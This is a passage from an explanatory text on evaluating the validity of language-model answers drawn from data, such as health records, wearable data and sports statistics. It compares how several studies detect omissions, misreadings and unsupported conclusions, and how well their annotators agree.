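The average accuracy score for each type of summary was between 8 and 10 out of 10. Completeness ranged from 7.5 for the main clinical concern to 10 for data quality. Some statements of the main concern omitted episodes of low glucose, and others did not emphasise events during the night.

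The completeness question detects omissions. The accuracy question detects misreadings, but it can't separate outright misreadings from partial ones because the clinician answers "no" whether a single detail or the central statement is wrong. It also detects illogical extrapolation if the clinician treats an unjustified conclusion as untrue.

Healey and colleagues sorted the errors in the inaccurate summaries by cause. One came from faulty code, which classified periods of normal glucose as prolonged high glucose. In three, GPT-4 misunderstood what to calculate, and in another three it suggested the wrong clinical conclusion. For example, it called high glucose a "notable concern" for a patient whose readings went above 180 only briefly, on three days. The readings don't justify the word "notable", so this is an illogical extrapolation even if every number in the summary is right. Accuracy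 was higher for patients with poorer glucose control, perhaps because alarming adjectives fit their records better.

A list of causes is useful for repairing a system, but the causes don't match the four faults one to one. Faulty code and a misunderstood task can both produce a misreading, and the patient who reads the answer can't tell which one caused it. Healey and colleagues also warn that they may have missed other coding errors.

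On the safety question, the experts found a different kind of misleading statement. GPT-4 described one patient's glucose as "relatively stable" without mentioning that it was persistently too high. This was a fair description of its variability, but the omission made it dangerous.

Another case shows why raters need a rule about background knowledge. Some readings were missing from periods of prolonged high glucose. A clinician would infer that the missing readings were probably high too, but GPT-4 did not. This is a fault only if the answer should interpret the record as a clinician would, rather than report only what the sensor recorded.

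### Questions that combine several faults

In *Transforming Wearable Data into Health Insights Using Large Language Model Agents*, Merrill, Paruchuri and colleagues (2024) tested an agent that answers questions about data from smartwatches and fitness trackers. The agent writes code, searches the web and revises its plan as it goes. They compared it with a simpler system that used the same model, Google's Gemini Ultra 1.0, but wrote its code in a single step. The data were daily summaries and exercise logs for four synthetic users, modelled on the records of 30,000 real users.

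Twelve annotators who were familiar with sleep and fitness data graded answers to 172 open-ended questions, such as "What is my fitness like?" At least three annotators graded each answer without knowing which system had written it. Three of their yes/no questions are relevant to validity:

| Item | Question | Fault it should detect |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | "Does this response reference all relevant user data?" | Omission |
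| Interpretation | "Does this response properly interpret referenced user data?" | Misreading |
| Logic | "Does this response contain evidence of correct reasoning and logic?" | Illogical extrapolation |

These questions seem to cover the main faults, but the scores on two of them are harder to interpret. The interpretation question comes with a note instructing annotators to consider missing interpretations as well as proper ones, so a "no" can mean either that the answer misread a heart rate or that it reported the heart rate without explaining it. The logic question requires only "evidence of" correct reasoning, so an answer with one sound inference and one unsound inference could pass.

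Annotators also rated the overall reasoning from 1 to 5. Converted to a 100-point scale, the agent's ratings averaged 68 and the simpler system's averaged 52. Annotators considered 83% of the agent's answers acceptable or better. The five levels are described in terms of how well the model understood the question and how fully it answered, with the top level for going "above and beyond". The descriptions don't cover whether the answer's statements match the data, so the scores are good evidence that annotators preferred the agent's answers but weaker evidence that those answers were valid.

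The annotators had little experience with Python, which the systems used to write their code, so Merrill and colleagues had Gemini Ultra translate the code into plain English. They acknowledge that this may have introduced noise. For example, if a user asked for their average step count over the last 30 days and the code averaged the whole record, a translation such as "the code calculates the average" could hide the error, and the result alone would look reasonable.

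Seven data scientists who could read the code graded it separately. They checked whether it used the right columns and time frame, and whether the final answer contained invented data. The agent scored significantly higher than the simpler system on avoiding invented data and on overall code quality, but not on columns or time frame. Its advantage with the annotators therefore doesn't show that it selected the data more accurately.

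In interviews, two annotators and two of the data scientists all said they gave higher marks for personalisation when an answer contained numbers. One said they would answer "yes" as long as there were "numerical insights". The same person preferred an answer that compared the user's sleep with the recommended amount over one that only reported the hours slept. The data scientists' instructions encouraged the same preference. If a user asks "Do I run enough?", the reply "you ran three times this week" fails on personalisation, but adding that this is a healthy amount makes it pass.

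This preference makes sense for health advice, since most users want to know what their numbers mean. But the running log alone can't establish that three runs a week is healthy. A rater who rewards the fuller reply is rewarding outside knowledge, and the score will rise even when the added judgement is wrong for that user. Raters said in the interviews that advice was hard to assess without knowing more about the user's life, which also suggests that they were judging more than whether the answer followed from the data.

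### When raters ignore the numbers

A later Google project explicitly separated numerical accuracy from answer quality. In *The Anatomy of a Personal Health Agent*, Heydari, Gu and colleagues (2025) built a system from three specialised agents, for data analysis, health knowledge and coaching. A coordinating model selects agents for each question and lets them build on each other's work. Heydari and colleagues compared this system with a version in which the three agents answer independently and with a re-creation of the single agent that Merrill and colleagues had tested. All three systems used Gemini 2.0.

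Another Gemini model simulated 50 users with different health profiles, based on data from a wearable study. Each one talked to all three systems, producing 150 conversations. Twenty people with experience of wearables and five health experts then scored every conversation without knowing which system was involved. The two groups spent about 770 hours on this.

Heydari and colleagues told both groups that "numeric accuracy is not the focus". They asked raters to ignore slight differences in figures such as sleep duration, which the systems might have calculated differently. They also warned that the data in a user's profile might not match the data in the conversation, which gave raters a second reason to disregard a wrong number.

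The instruction has a reasonable purpose, since two systems can calculate an average in different but defensible ways, and raters could waste hours on the discrepancy. However, it sets no limit beyond which a difference counts as an error. Raters using the rubric can catch a gross misreading, such as treating a low reading as high, but they will probably miss a false figure that looks plausible.

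The rubric is better suited to omissions. One item measures whether the system used all the relevant personal data, from 1 for none to 5 for all or nearly all of it. For interpretation, the experts answered two questions, one about whether the system had interpreted the data correctly and one about whether its interpretation was appropriate and useful. The published score combines them, so a correct but unhelpful interpretation can score the same as a helpful but flawed one. This table shows the results on a 100-point scale:

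| Item | Raters | Single agent | Independent agents | Coordinated agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use of relevant data | Wearable users | 59.7 | 54.9 | 70.3 |
| Use of relevant data | Experts | 44.9 | 46.9 | 69.4 |
| Interpretation of data | Wearable users | 69.1 | 64.8 | 76.5 |
| Interpretation of data | Experts | 62.7 | 63.9 | 77.2 |
| Overall quality | Wearable users | 82.3 | 82.7 | 85.1 |
| Overall quality | Experts | 65.2 | 70.8 | 84.8 |

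The coordinated system came first on every item, but its lead varied greatly. Wearable users rated it 15.4 points above the independent agents for use of relevant data but only 2.4 points above them for overall quality. Among the experts, the gaps were 22.5 and 14.0 points. The users noticed that data were missing but hardly lowered the overall grade, so a study that collected only overall grades from ordinary users would have missed most of the difference in omissions.

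Heydari and colleagues tested the calculations separately. Code from the data-analysis agent passed 75.5% of 173 tests at the first attempt, compared with 58.4% for the underlying model alone. With up to five attempts, the agent's pass rate rose to 79.0%. Many of the tests covered awkward cases such as limited data, so the failure rate isn't an estimate of how often a user would see a wrong number, but it is high enough that raters shouldn't assume the numbers are right.

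Another experiment in the same project found that users can trust one model's answers much more than another's without judging them better grounded in the data. Seventeen users judged answers to 50 health questions that included personal details such as age or an existing illness. They considered 96.9% of the health-knowledge agent's answers trustworthy, compared with 38.7% for the underlying model. Yet they judged 95.6% of the agent's answers to be grounded in the data, slightly fewer than the 98.6% for the underlying model. The agent also won 76.9% of comparisons on the credibility of its citations, which may explain why users trusted it more. Trustworthiness ratings would therefore have been a misleading substitute for this measure of validity.

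### Grading with and without the record

In *Toward Personalized Sleep Guidance from Wearable Data Using Language Models*, Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran one evaluation in which raters could not see the data and another in which they could. They had sleep and activity records from 1,500 Fitbit users, covering 14 to 60 days each. They used these records to train a very small model (0.8 billion parameters) to write a summary of the user's sleep, an analysis of the main pattern, a recommendation and a follow-up plan.

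For the first evaluation, five medical students rated the guidance for 90 users on 16 items, each from 1 to 5. Three students rated each piece of guidance, and none of them saw the sleep record. The average was 4.99 for safety and 4.06 for overall quality. All four parts of the guidance scored 5.00 for consistency, meaning that they did not contradict themselves or each other, but the score did not measure whether they contradicted the record. An answer that claimed throughout that missed appointments had risen at Clinic A would also be consistent in this sense, even if the data showed no rise.

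Students also rated whether the summary and the pattern analysis clearly presented all the important sleep data, and the averages were 4.96 and 4.99. These two ratings are more puzzling, because a student who has not seen the record can't know whether the guidance left out a week of bad nights. The scores can show only that the guidance was clear and seemed complete.

In the second evaluation, raters could see the record. Five physicians and medical students from the research team compared guidance from three systems for 30 users, and two of them rated each piece of guidance. The systems were the small model, the commercial GPT Health, and a larger model with 4 billion parameters. Tan and colleagues had trained the larger model only on finished guidance, but they had also trained the small model to note patterns and choose evidence as intermediate steps. The outputs appeared in random order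 under anonymous labels.

Raters used the original 16 items and two new ones. *Data accuracy* measured whether every statement about the user's data, including values, dates, periods and changes over time, matched the record, so a low score indicates misreading. *Use of the data* measured whether the interpretations and the reasons for the advice were based on what the record showed, so a low score indicates illogical extrapolation.

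| Average score, 1 to 5 | Data accuracy | Use of the data | Overall quality | Original 16 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 4.98 | 4.88 | 4.47 | 4.87 |
| GPT Health | 4.08 | 4.43 | 3.80 | 4.65 |
| Larger model | 4.67 | 4.28 | 3.90 | 4.69 |

GPT Health and the larger model score within 0.04 points of each other on the original items. The larger model scores 0.59 points higher on data accuracy, since GPT Health made more mistakes about what the record contained. The original rubric would have hidden this substantial difference. GPT Health scores higher on use of the data because it supported its advice better, so the two systems need different improvements.

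The reversal is tentative, because it rests on a gap of 0.15 points across 30 cases. Two additional physicians, who each rated five of the cases, scored GPT Health below the larger model on both new items, data accuracy (3.80 against 4.70) and use of the data (4.10 against 4.20). Both groups of raters therefore found GPT Health weaker on data accuracy, but only the first group found it better at using the data.

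Even with this rubric, a low score for data accuracy does not distinguish an outright misreading from a partial one. Low scores on the items about presenting all the important data could reveal omissions once raters could see the record, but Tan and colleagues report these scores only as part of the 16-item average.

### Incorrect content and missing content

Lu, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing predictive modeling for respiratory support with LLM-driven guideline adherence*, counted omissions separately in a study of breathing support in intensive care. Doctors often have to choose between a high-flow nasal cannula, which delivers oxygen through the nose, and noninvasive ventilation, which supports breathing without a tube in the windpipe. The researchers gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet a patient's recent measurements and clinical notes, a summary of the treatment guidelines,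 and the recommendation of a separate predictive model. Claude then recommended a treatment and explained why.

Three critical care physicians reviewed 20 cases. Lu and colleagues chose varied and difficult cases, including some in which Claude disagreed with the predictive model, so the error rates are not estimates for ordinary patients. The physicians recorded incorrect content in three explanations and considered it clinically significant in all three. They recorded missing important content in six. If they had been asked only whether each explanation was accurate, the results might not have shown that omissions were more common than false statements.

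The physicians also answered some questions in pairs. They recorded whether Claude had retrieved the evidence correctly, and separately whether it had retrieved anything incorrectly or left out clinical information. They answered "yes" to the first question in 19 of the 20 cases and to the second in six, so both were true of at least five cases. Similarly, they judged the reasoning correct in 19 cases but found an incorrect rationale in four, so at least three cases had both. Paired questions let graders record that an answer is partly right, which a single yes/no question can't do. To identify partial misreadings, however, the researchers would have to ask about incorrect and missing information separately.

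The physicians also rated the potential harm in cases with errors, judging it unlikely in seven cases, moderately likely in three and highly likely in one. In two cases, the possible result was severe harm or death. These ratings cover 11 cases, which Lu and colleagues describe as having incorrect or missing content. But three cases had incorrect content and six had missing content, which makes nine at most. A table listing the faults in each case would have resolved the discrepancy and shown whether omissions or false statements were more dangerous.

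The physicians' overall verdict doesn't measure whether Claude's answer followed from the data, because a physician can reasonably disagree with an answer that follows from everything the model received. Claude's recommendation followed the guidelines in 19 cases, but the physicians agreed with it in only 13. Some of them pointed to complications that can make noninvasive ventilation unsafe, such as vomiting blood, right-sided heart failure or an altered mental state, which Claude had not recognised as reasons to avoid it. If the notes mentioned the complication, Claude overlooked relevant data. But some of these conditions need a bedside assessment and may not appear in the record, and in several cases either treatment was acceptable.

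### Tracing a low score to its cause

Unlike more detailed methods, grading whole answers lets experts judge each answer in the form in which a patient or doctor would read it. They can notice if it is too long, emphasises the wrong thing or would frighten someone unnecessarily. However, researchers usually have to examine the answers again to find out which fault lowered the grade.

In *Evaluating large language models for assessment of psychosis risk*, Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, rated the severity and frequency of symptoms from interview transcripts and wrote a short summary to justify each rating. Two experts graded a random tenth of these summaries for inaccuracies and omissions. They also found that 2.7% contained an invented detail that affected the rating, usually a claim that a symptom was distressing or disrupted daily life. The model had taken the idea from the scoring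 instructions in its prompt.

The experts then examined the 15 cases in which the model's ratings differed most from those of the researchers who had assessed the participants:

| Explanation | Cases |
|---|---|
| The model treated an experience within the normal range as a symptom | 8 |
| The transcript mentioned symptoms that belonged to a different part of the assessment | 4 |
| The model's rating was right, judging by the transcript | 2 |
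| The model misinterpreted a situation | 1 |

The most common problem resembles illogical extrapolation. The model can accurately report that a participant feels mistrustful after being treated badly, but wrongly rate that mistrust as a sign of psychosis. It misunderstood what participants said much less often. In two cases the model was not at fault, because the researchers had apparently used information from outside the transcript. Fifteen extreme cases are too few to establish how common each problem is, but they show that fixing the same low score can require a better definition of a symptom, a different division of the transcript or a correction to the reference ratings.

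The experts also rated symptoms from the summaries alone, and their severity ratings correlated at 0.87 with the model's. This is weak evidence that the summaries were faithful, because a summary that invented distress would lead an expert to the same inflated rating as the model. The experts' severity ratings also correlated at 0.86 with the researchers', which is stronger evidence because the researchers had not relied on the summaries.

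Tan and colleagues also examined guidance from GPT-5.6-Sol, a general-purpose OpenAI model, by comparing it with reference guidance that the same model had produced through a longer process with several checks. They found that 99% of the numbers in the guidance they examined were in the user's record, but the advice could still be wrong. The model told a 69-year-old woman who slept too little to allow more time for sleep, although her record showed that she already spent about 70 minutes awake in bed, mostly after first falling asleep. A rater who only checked the numbers would probably have approved this guidance. A score of 3 out of 5 for overall quality would have indicated a problem, but not that the model had wrongly inferred from her short sleep that she spent too little time in bed.

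## Studies in which annotators mark each error

When experts grade whole answers, researchers often have to go back and find out what lowered a grade. They can avoid this by asking annotators to mark each error and record its type.

### The procedure

Suppose a model tells the manager of the two clinics: "Missed appointments fell at both clinics. The fall at Clinic A was 25%, so reminders worked. Patients liked the messages." Annotators would work through this answer in five steps:

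1. Split the answer into statements.
2. Check each statement against the data.
3. Mark the words that are wrong.
4. Give each marked passage a type.
5. Compare the annotators' marks and settle disagreements by vote or discussion.

The first four steps might produce this:

| Statement | What the records show | Words marked | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed appointments fell at both clinics | Clinic B's figure rose from 80 to 82 | "both clinics" | Contradicts the data |
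| The fall at Clinic A was 25% | A fall from 120 to 90 | None | None |
| So reminders worked | Clinic A also began evening hours | "so reminders worked" | Unsupported conclusion |
| Patients liked the messages | Nothing about patients' opinions | The whole statement | Not checkable |

A developer can see from this table that the answer contains a partial misreading and an illogical extrapolation, and can see which words to fix. But annotators have to make many more decisions, and they can disagree about whether there is an error, where it starts and ends, and how to classify it.

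### Errors in basketball reports

Thomson and Reiter introduced this method for texts that computers write from data. They collected 21 basketball reports from three systems, averaging 289 words each, and hired annotators through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Eighteen people attempted a qualifying task, which required finding at least 70% of the known errors in a text. Ten made no effort, four failed, and one passed but took no further work. The remaining three annotated all 21 reports, at a cost of about $30 per report.

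The annotators skipped the first step and marked passages directly in a Word document. They gave each passage a type and a correction. Thomson and Reiter then combined the three sets of marks by majority opinion and counted 418 errors, about 20 per report. The systems date from 2017 to 2020, so this error rate is now history, but the pattern of disagreement is still informative:

| Type of error | Errors | All three annotators agreed | One annotator did not mark it |
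|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 184 | 124 | 42 |
| Name | 105 | 75 | 21 |
| Word | 80 | 29 | 27 |
| Context | 19 | 7 | 9 |
| Not checkable | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Other | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| No majority for any type | 21 | 0 | 14 |
| Total | 418 | 237 | 117 |

A word error is a wrong word that is neither a number nor a name, such as "strong" used to describe a half in which the team played badly. A context error is a phrase that leads the reader to a false inference.

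Fleiss' kappa for the type of error was 0.79, which is high. However, the annotators disagreed about 181 errors, and in 117 of these cases one of them had not marked anything. Thomson and Reiter inspected such cases and concluded that most were real errors that the annotator had missed. The kappa of 0.79 seems to exclude these misses. If a miss counts as a separate label, their table of disagreements gives a kappa of about 0.58.

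Even 0.58 is probably too high. Thomson and Reiter had already corrected marks that broke their guidelines, such as a wrong day of the week labelled as a word error when the rules made it a name error. At least two annotators also marked each of the 418 errors, because the majority vote removed any error that only one person noticed. The study is therefore good evidence that annotators agree on what to call an error once they have seen it, but it also shows that a single annotator will overlook many errors. Thomson and Reiter recommend three annotators per text, because using five cost more and made little difference.

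Agreement also depended on the type of error. All three annotators agreed on 67% of the number errors and 71% of the name errors, but on only 36% of the word errors and 37% of the context errors. Annotators may agree less about analytical answers than about basketball scores, because analytical answers contain many phrases like "a sharp fall" and "as a result", where a mistake would be a word or context error.

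Annotators sometimes disagreed because an error could be marked in more than one valid way. One sentence said Lou Williams had 30 points and 6 rebounds, but those were Solomon Hill's figures, and Williams had 14 and 1. An annotator could mark two wrong numbers or one wrong name. Thomson and Reiter told annotators to choose the marking with the fewest errors, but this rule doesn't help when both markings have one error. Similarly, if a model wrote that missed appointments at Clinic B fell from 120 to 90, but those were another clinic's figures, an annotator could mark one wrong clinic or two wrong numbers. Error counts from two studies are therefore comparable only if the studies used the same counting rules.

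Annotators also understood some words differently. Some took a team's "frontcourt" to mean three players and others two, so they disagreed about whether the frontcourt "did most of the damage". Thomson and Reiter tried adding a glossary but dropped it, partly because people who thought they knew a word didn't look it up.

Researchers can also use a set of marked errors to test an automatic checker. Thomson and Reiter tried this with a program that extracts facts from a report and compares them with the game data. The program found 34% of the number errors and 39% of the name errors, but it could not detect word or context errors.

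### Agreement about words, texts and systems

*Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent, 2026) compared four systems that write texts from weather data, ice hockey results, phone specifications, charts and encyclopedia entries. Three researchers from the project marked four types of error in 240 texts, and the study measured agreement at several levels of detail. In one example, the data give an actor's year of birth as 1981, but the text gives 1991 and adds that she "used to be a popular Indian television actor". The year is an incorrect fact. "Popular" and "Indian" are not checkable, because the data don't mention her popularity or nationality. "Used to be" is misleading, because it suggests that she is no longer alive. The fourth type, "other", covers problems such as repetition and bad grammar.

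The table shows Krippendorff's alpha for each type:

| What the annotators had to agree on | All errors | Incorrect fact | Not checkable | Misleading | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which words are wrong | 0.369 | 0.370 | 0.399 | 0.020 | 0.342 |
| How many errors each text has | 0.578 | 0.549 | 0.530 | 0.033 | 0.710 |
| How many errors each system makes on average | 0.902 | 0.810 | 0.498 | −0.072 | 0.871 |

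Overall agreement rises from the top row to the bottom because small differences cancel out. If a text describes a phone's battery wrongly, one annotator might mark "5000 mAh" and another "Li-Ion 5000 mAh", but both count one error. An annotator who is too strict about one text and too lenient about another can still give the system a fair average. The annotators could therefore rank the systems reliably, but they would disagree about exactly which words a developer should fix.

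The 0.902 also reflects how much the systems' error rates differed. In the ice hockey reports, for example, the best system averaged 0.22 errors per text and the worst averaged 4.47. Annotators would find it harder to agree on how to rank two systems with similar error rates.

Agreement on misleading statements stayed near zero even after averaging, which suggests that the annotators meant different things by "misleading". If they had shared an idea of what the word meant and made only occasional slips, averaging should have cancelled out the slips and raised agreement. The rarity of misleading statements may also have lowered alpha. When OpenAI's GPT-5.1 marked the same 240 texts, it found 284 incorrect facts but only 35 misleading passages. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro found 95 misleading passages, so how rare they seem depends on the annotator.

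This matters for validity because the four faults are not spread evenly across these error types. Misreadings are incorrect facts, and the annotators agreed fairly well on those. Many illogical extrapolations and omissions are harmful because they mislead the reader, and the annotators agreed least on misleading errors.

Much of the disagreement about words comes from deciding where an error begins and ends. *Enoki* (2026), which presents a system for detecting hallucinations, reports that annotators often mark a whole phrase that contains the error instead of the smallest part that is wrong. Kappa needs a fixed set of items to label, so many studies use an *F1 score* to compare marked passages. To calculate it, researchers take the share of one annotator's marked text that the other also marked, do the same in the other direction, and combine the two shares:

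F1 = 2 × (first share × second share) / (first share + second share)

F1 is 0 when the marks never overlap and 1 when they are identical. It can be low even when two annotators agree completely about what is wrong with a sentence. Suppose one marks "both" in "Missed appointments fell at both clinics" and the other marks "at both clinics". The second annotator marked all 4 of the first one's characters, but the first marked only 4 of the second one's 15, so F1 is 0.42.

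A low F1 can also mean that annotators found different errors. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), two people marked errors in a similar number of passages in longer summaries, 176 and 154. Those totals alone would have suggested agreement, but F1 was only 0.340, and it fell to 0.199 when the passages also had to have the same error type. For shorter summaries, the figures were 0.284 and 0.106. Unclear boundaries probably don't fully explain scores this low. Agreement on translation errors is not much better. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reports a maximum F1 of 0.51 between human annotations.

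### Checking the annotators

When annotators' marks overlap little, it is unclear whose are right. Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Span Annotators*, compared marks by people and language models, then checked a sample of both. For texts written from data, they used 1,200 weather forecasts, phone descriptions and football reports. They tested 230 online workers on a few examples and invited the 50 whose marks best matched the researchers' own.

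Kasner and colleagues then examined 108 of the workers' marks:

| Verdict on the mark | Number |
|---|---|
| Correct | 49 |
| Partly correct | 4 |
| Wrong type of error | 17 |
| Incorrect | 31 |
| Impossible to decide | 7 |

Fewer than half of the workers' annotations were fully correct, although the workers had passed a test that most people failed. Thomson and Reiter's annotators mainly missed errors, whereas these workers also marked many correct passages as errors. A majority vote would remove some false alarms, but 725 of the 1,200 texts had only one annotator.

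The check has its own weaknesses. Only one researcher judged each mark, and the researchers did not agree closely with each other either. When seven of them annotated the same 12 texts, their average F1 was 0.444. The sample may also exaggerate the problem. Kasner and colleagues took equal numbers of the models' marks from each error type, and if they did the same for the workers' marks, rare and difficult types would be over-represented.

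They also checked 216 marks by six models, half of them from a task about propaganda in news articles, and judged 49.5% correct. The online workers had annotated the texts written from data, and experts had annotated the news articles. The models were current in early 2025, so the 49.5% figure is weak evidence about today's models. A more lasting finding is that the models' correct marks had only a 24% overlap with the human annotations, or 51% if the type was ignored. Many of the models' correct marks were therefore missing from the human annotations, and a study that treats one person's marks as the truth will count them as mistakes.

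Researchers still take models seriously as annotators because they are much cheaper. The workers cost about $500 per 1,000 texts, while OpenAI's o3-mini, one of the better models in the study, cost $3.60.

### What scientists notice without a list

Annotators can record only the error types researchers give them, so the source of those types matters. Martin-Boyle and colleagues derived theirs from experts' complaints. Two scientists wrote 68 questions about their own papers, had a system answer them from the papers, and commented on each answer. The scientists and a model developer then labelled the comments. They produced 49 labels, of which 20 came from both the scientists and the developer, 15 only from the scientists, and 14 only from the developer.

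One answer described how engineers had tested an array of microphones before putting it into use. The developer labelled the answer as lacking detail and crucial information. The scientist could identify the missing information, which was the main test that the team had carried out first and learned most from.

In three long meetings, the research team merged the labels into 20 error patterns in seven categories: incorrect answers, hallucinations, incomplete answers, misunderstood questions, failures to combine sources, formatting problems and system failures. They then turned the scheme into a list of 34 questions and tested it on ten other scientists, who each judged 12 answers about their own papers, first freely and then with the list. The table shows how many of the ten reported each error:

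| Error | Commenting freely | Using the list |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood the paper | 10 | 0 |
| Got details wrong | 8 | 2 |
| Missed the main point | 8 | 1 |
| Left out finer details | 8 | 1 |
| Ignored a whole paper | 1 | 2 |
| Invented page, table or figure numbers | 1 | 2 |
| Invented citation details | 1 | 8 |

The second column appears to count only newly noticed errors, since a scientist who had just reported a misunderstanding would be unlikely to stop seeing it. The scientists needed the list mainly to notice invented citation details. They needed little help to find misreadings and major omissions in answers about their own work.

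The study had no comparison group that read the answers twice without the list, so the scientists may have found some of the new errors because they had more time. But extra time should have raised the other counts too, and only the citation count rose by much. The system used Mixtral, a small open model that is now old, so the study doesn't show how often current models invent citations. The scientists also found the complete list of 34 questions tiring.

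### Sorting wrong diagnoses by cause

Some studies start from answers known to be wrong and ask experts to label the cause. In *Multiple large language models versus experienced physicians in diagnosing challenging cases*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on the records of 67 difficult cases, all with digestive symptoms. They gave each case to each model four times, asking for several possible diagnoses each time. Of the 1,876 answers, 928 contained no diagnosis that was correct or close enough to be useful.

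Two senior gastroenterologists, specialists in the digestive system, assigned each wrong answer one of five causes: ignoring key clues, misinterpreting key clues, lack of knowledge, poor reasoning or refusing to answer. For the two weakest models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, the main cause was ignored clues, at 56.0% and 54.8% of wrong answers. Lack of knowledge accounted for another 19.3% and 32.3%. It had almost disappeared in the three best models, all from 2024. The counts below follow from the percentages that Yang and colleagues report:

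| Model | Wrong answers | Ignored clues | Misinterpreted clues | Lack of knowledge | Poor reasoning or refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96 | 70 (72.9%) | 18 (18.8%) | 4 (4.2%) | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 90 | 50 (55.6%) | 35 (38.9%) | 0 | 5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64 | 25 (39.1%) | 35 (54.7%) | 0 | 4 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus each misinterpreted clues 35 times. These errors made up a larger share of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's wrong answers because it ignored clues half as often and so had fewer wrong answers in total. Studies that sort errors by type should report counts as well as shares, because a reader who saw only the percentages could think the newer model misinterpreted clues more often.

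The two gastroenterologists disagreed about only 77 of the 928 answers, and kappa was 0.859. This is surprisingly high, since raters in other studies agree much less about why an answer failed. Several features of the design probably helped:

- **Known errors.** The raters did not have to find the errors or mark their boundaries, which caused most of the disagreement in the studies of marked passages.
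- **Shared preparation.** Both raters belonged to the panel of three that had discussed every diagnosis and decided which were wrong. They had probably formed a common view of each case before they labelled the causes.
- **Hindsight.** They had the final diagnosis, which makes it easier to say which clues were important.
- **Repetition.** The 928 answers came from only 67 cases, an average of about 14 wrong answers per case. Models often repeated themselves, so one shared opinion about a case could produce many agreements.

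The kappa is therefore good evidence that these two specialists labeled these cases similarly. Two annotators who didn't know each other would probably agree less on 928 unrelated cases.

The labels also may not describe what the models did. A model that suggests the wrong disease may have ignored a clue or given it too little weight, and the raters had to infer which had happened from a list of diagnoses. The study judged answers by whether they were true, not by whether they followed from the record.

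A separate check in the same study came closer to measuring validity. Four physicians in two groups compared every answer with the patient's record to find invented details, such as symptoms or tests that the record did not mention. They found such details in 685 answers, with a kappa of 0.906. For six of the seven models, invented details were not significantly associated with a wrong diagnosis, so a model could support the right diagnosis with a symptom the patient never had.

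### Why omissions are hard to mark

Annotators mark an error by underlining the words that contain it, so they have nothing to underline when an answer leaves out relevant information. Studies that use this method therefore often exclude omissions. Song and colleagues told annotators not to count them, and Kasner and colleagues acknowledge that their method is poorly suited to omissions.

One workaround is to mark the words that the omission makes misleading. Kasner and colleagues allowed this by counting technically true statements that leave out important information as "misleading". In "Missed appointments fell by a quarter where reminders were tried", an annotator could mark "where reminders were tried", because Clinic B tried them too. But this puts omissions in the "misleading" category, on which Song and colleagues found almost no agreement. The workaround also fails when no particular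 words are at fault, as in the accurate statement "Missed appointments fell by a quarter at Clinic A".

To detect that omission, someone must first list what the answer should contain. For the manager's question, the list might have three items:

1. Missed appointments fell by a quarter at Clinic A.
2. They hardly changed at Clinic B.
3. Clinic A began evening hours in the same month.

An annotator can then check the answer against the list. The sentence about Clinic A makes one statement and has no errors, but it covers only one item in three. Summarisation researchers have long used a similar approach. Thomson and Reiter mention the Pyramid method, which checks whether a summary contains the expected content but does not look for mistakes in the rest. Error marking does not detect missing content, so a study of validity needs both methods.

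Without a check for missing content, a system can lower its error count by writing less. To test for this, Song and colleagues had two models score how much of the input each text covered. They found that their best small systems covered more of it than other systems of the same size, so the lower error rates of these systems did not come from writing less.

Sometimes only an expert knows what a good answer should include. In Martin-Boyle and colleagues' study, eight of the ten scientists noticed without prompting that an answer had missed the main point, because they had written the papers. One of them worried that a reader who didn't know a paper would not realise that the answer had ignored an important section. In the study of diagnoses, the final diagnosis told the raters which clues a good answer should have used.

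Experts may still disagree, but they do so earlier, when they write the list. One may consider evening hours essential and another a detail. They may also divide the content differently, so that leaving out Clinic B counts as one omission on one list and as two on another that separates the figures before and after reminders. It helps to write the list before reading the answer, because a fluent answer can seem complete even when it leaves facts out. Healey and colleagues' clinicians did this with their own descriptions of glucose records.

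Instructions can also exclude all omissions from what counts as an error. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) examines a model judge that a company used to check computer-written notes of medical consultations. Under its prompt, information in the transcript but missing from the note was not an error, so a note that left out a patient's allergy could pass as faithful. The researchers also tested a prompt without this exclusion and another that listed clinically significant omissions as errors.

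## Studies that compare the scope of a conclusion with the scope of its data

Annotators can mark "so reminders worked" as an unsupported conclusion, but they may disagree about how far a conclusion can go before it becomes illogical. Some researchers make this judgement more explicit by recording the scope of the data and the scope of the conclusion separately and then comparing the two. For the answer "Reminders will cut missed appointments by a quarter anywhere", the comparison might look like this:

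| | What the records support | What the answer asserts |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Two clinics | Every clinic |
| Time | The periods in the table | The future |
| Strength | A fall of a quarter at one clinic, almost no change at the other | A fall of a quarter every time |
| Cause | A fall after reminders began, at a clinic that also began evening hours | Reminders cause the fall |

This answer goes beyond the records in every row, while "Reminders cut missed appointments by a quarter at Clinic A" goes beyond them only in the last row.

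### Overgeneralisation in summaries of research

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 model-written summaries with the abstracts and articles they summarised. They coded a text as "generalised" if its conclusions had at least one of these features:

- **Generic:** the conclusion describes a whole category without a quantifier such as "many" or "75%", as in "parental warmth is protective".
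- **Present tense:** the conclusion presents a result as true now, not just in the sample.
- **Action-guiding:** the conclusion recommends something, such as a treatment.

A text with none of these was "restricted". If the original was restricted and its summary was generalised, the summary counted as an overgeneralisation. Two experts coded the texts, and a third researcher, who didn't know where each text came from, coded 100 of them. Kappa ranged from 0.79 to 0.95. Agreement was probably this high because the coders mostly looked for features of wording and did not have to decide whether the evidence justified a claim.

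The ten models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-4.5 from OpenAI, Claude 2, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Anthropic, LLaMA 2 70B and LLaMA 3.3 70B from Meta, and DeepSeek. Six of them summarised 100 medical abstracts with each of three prompts: a simple request, a request to work step by step, and an instruction not to introduce inaccuracies. Twenty of the original abstracts had generalised conclusions. The table shows how many of the 100 summaries did:

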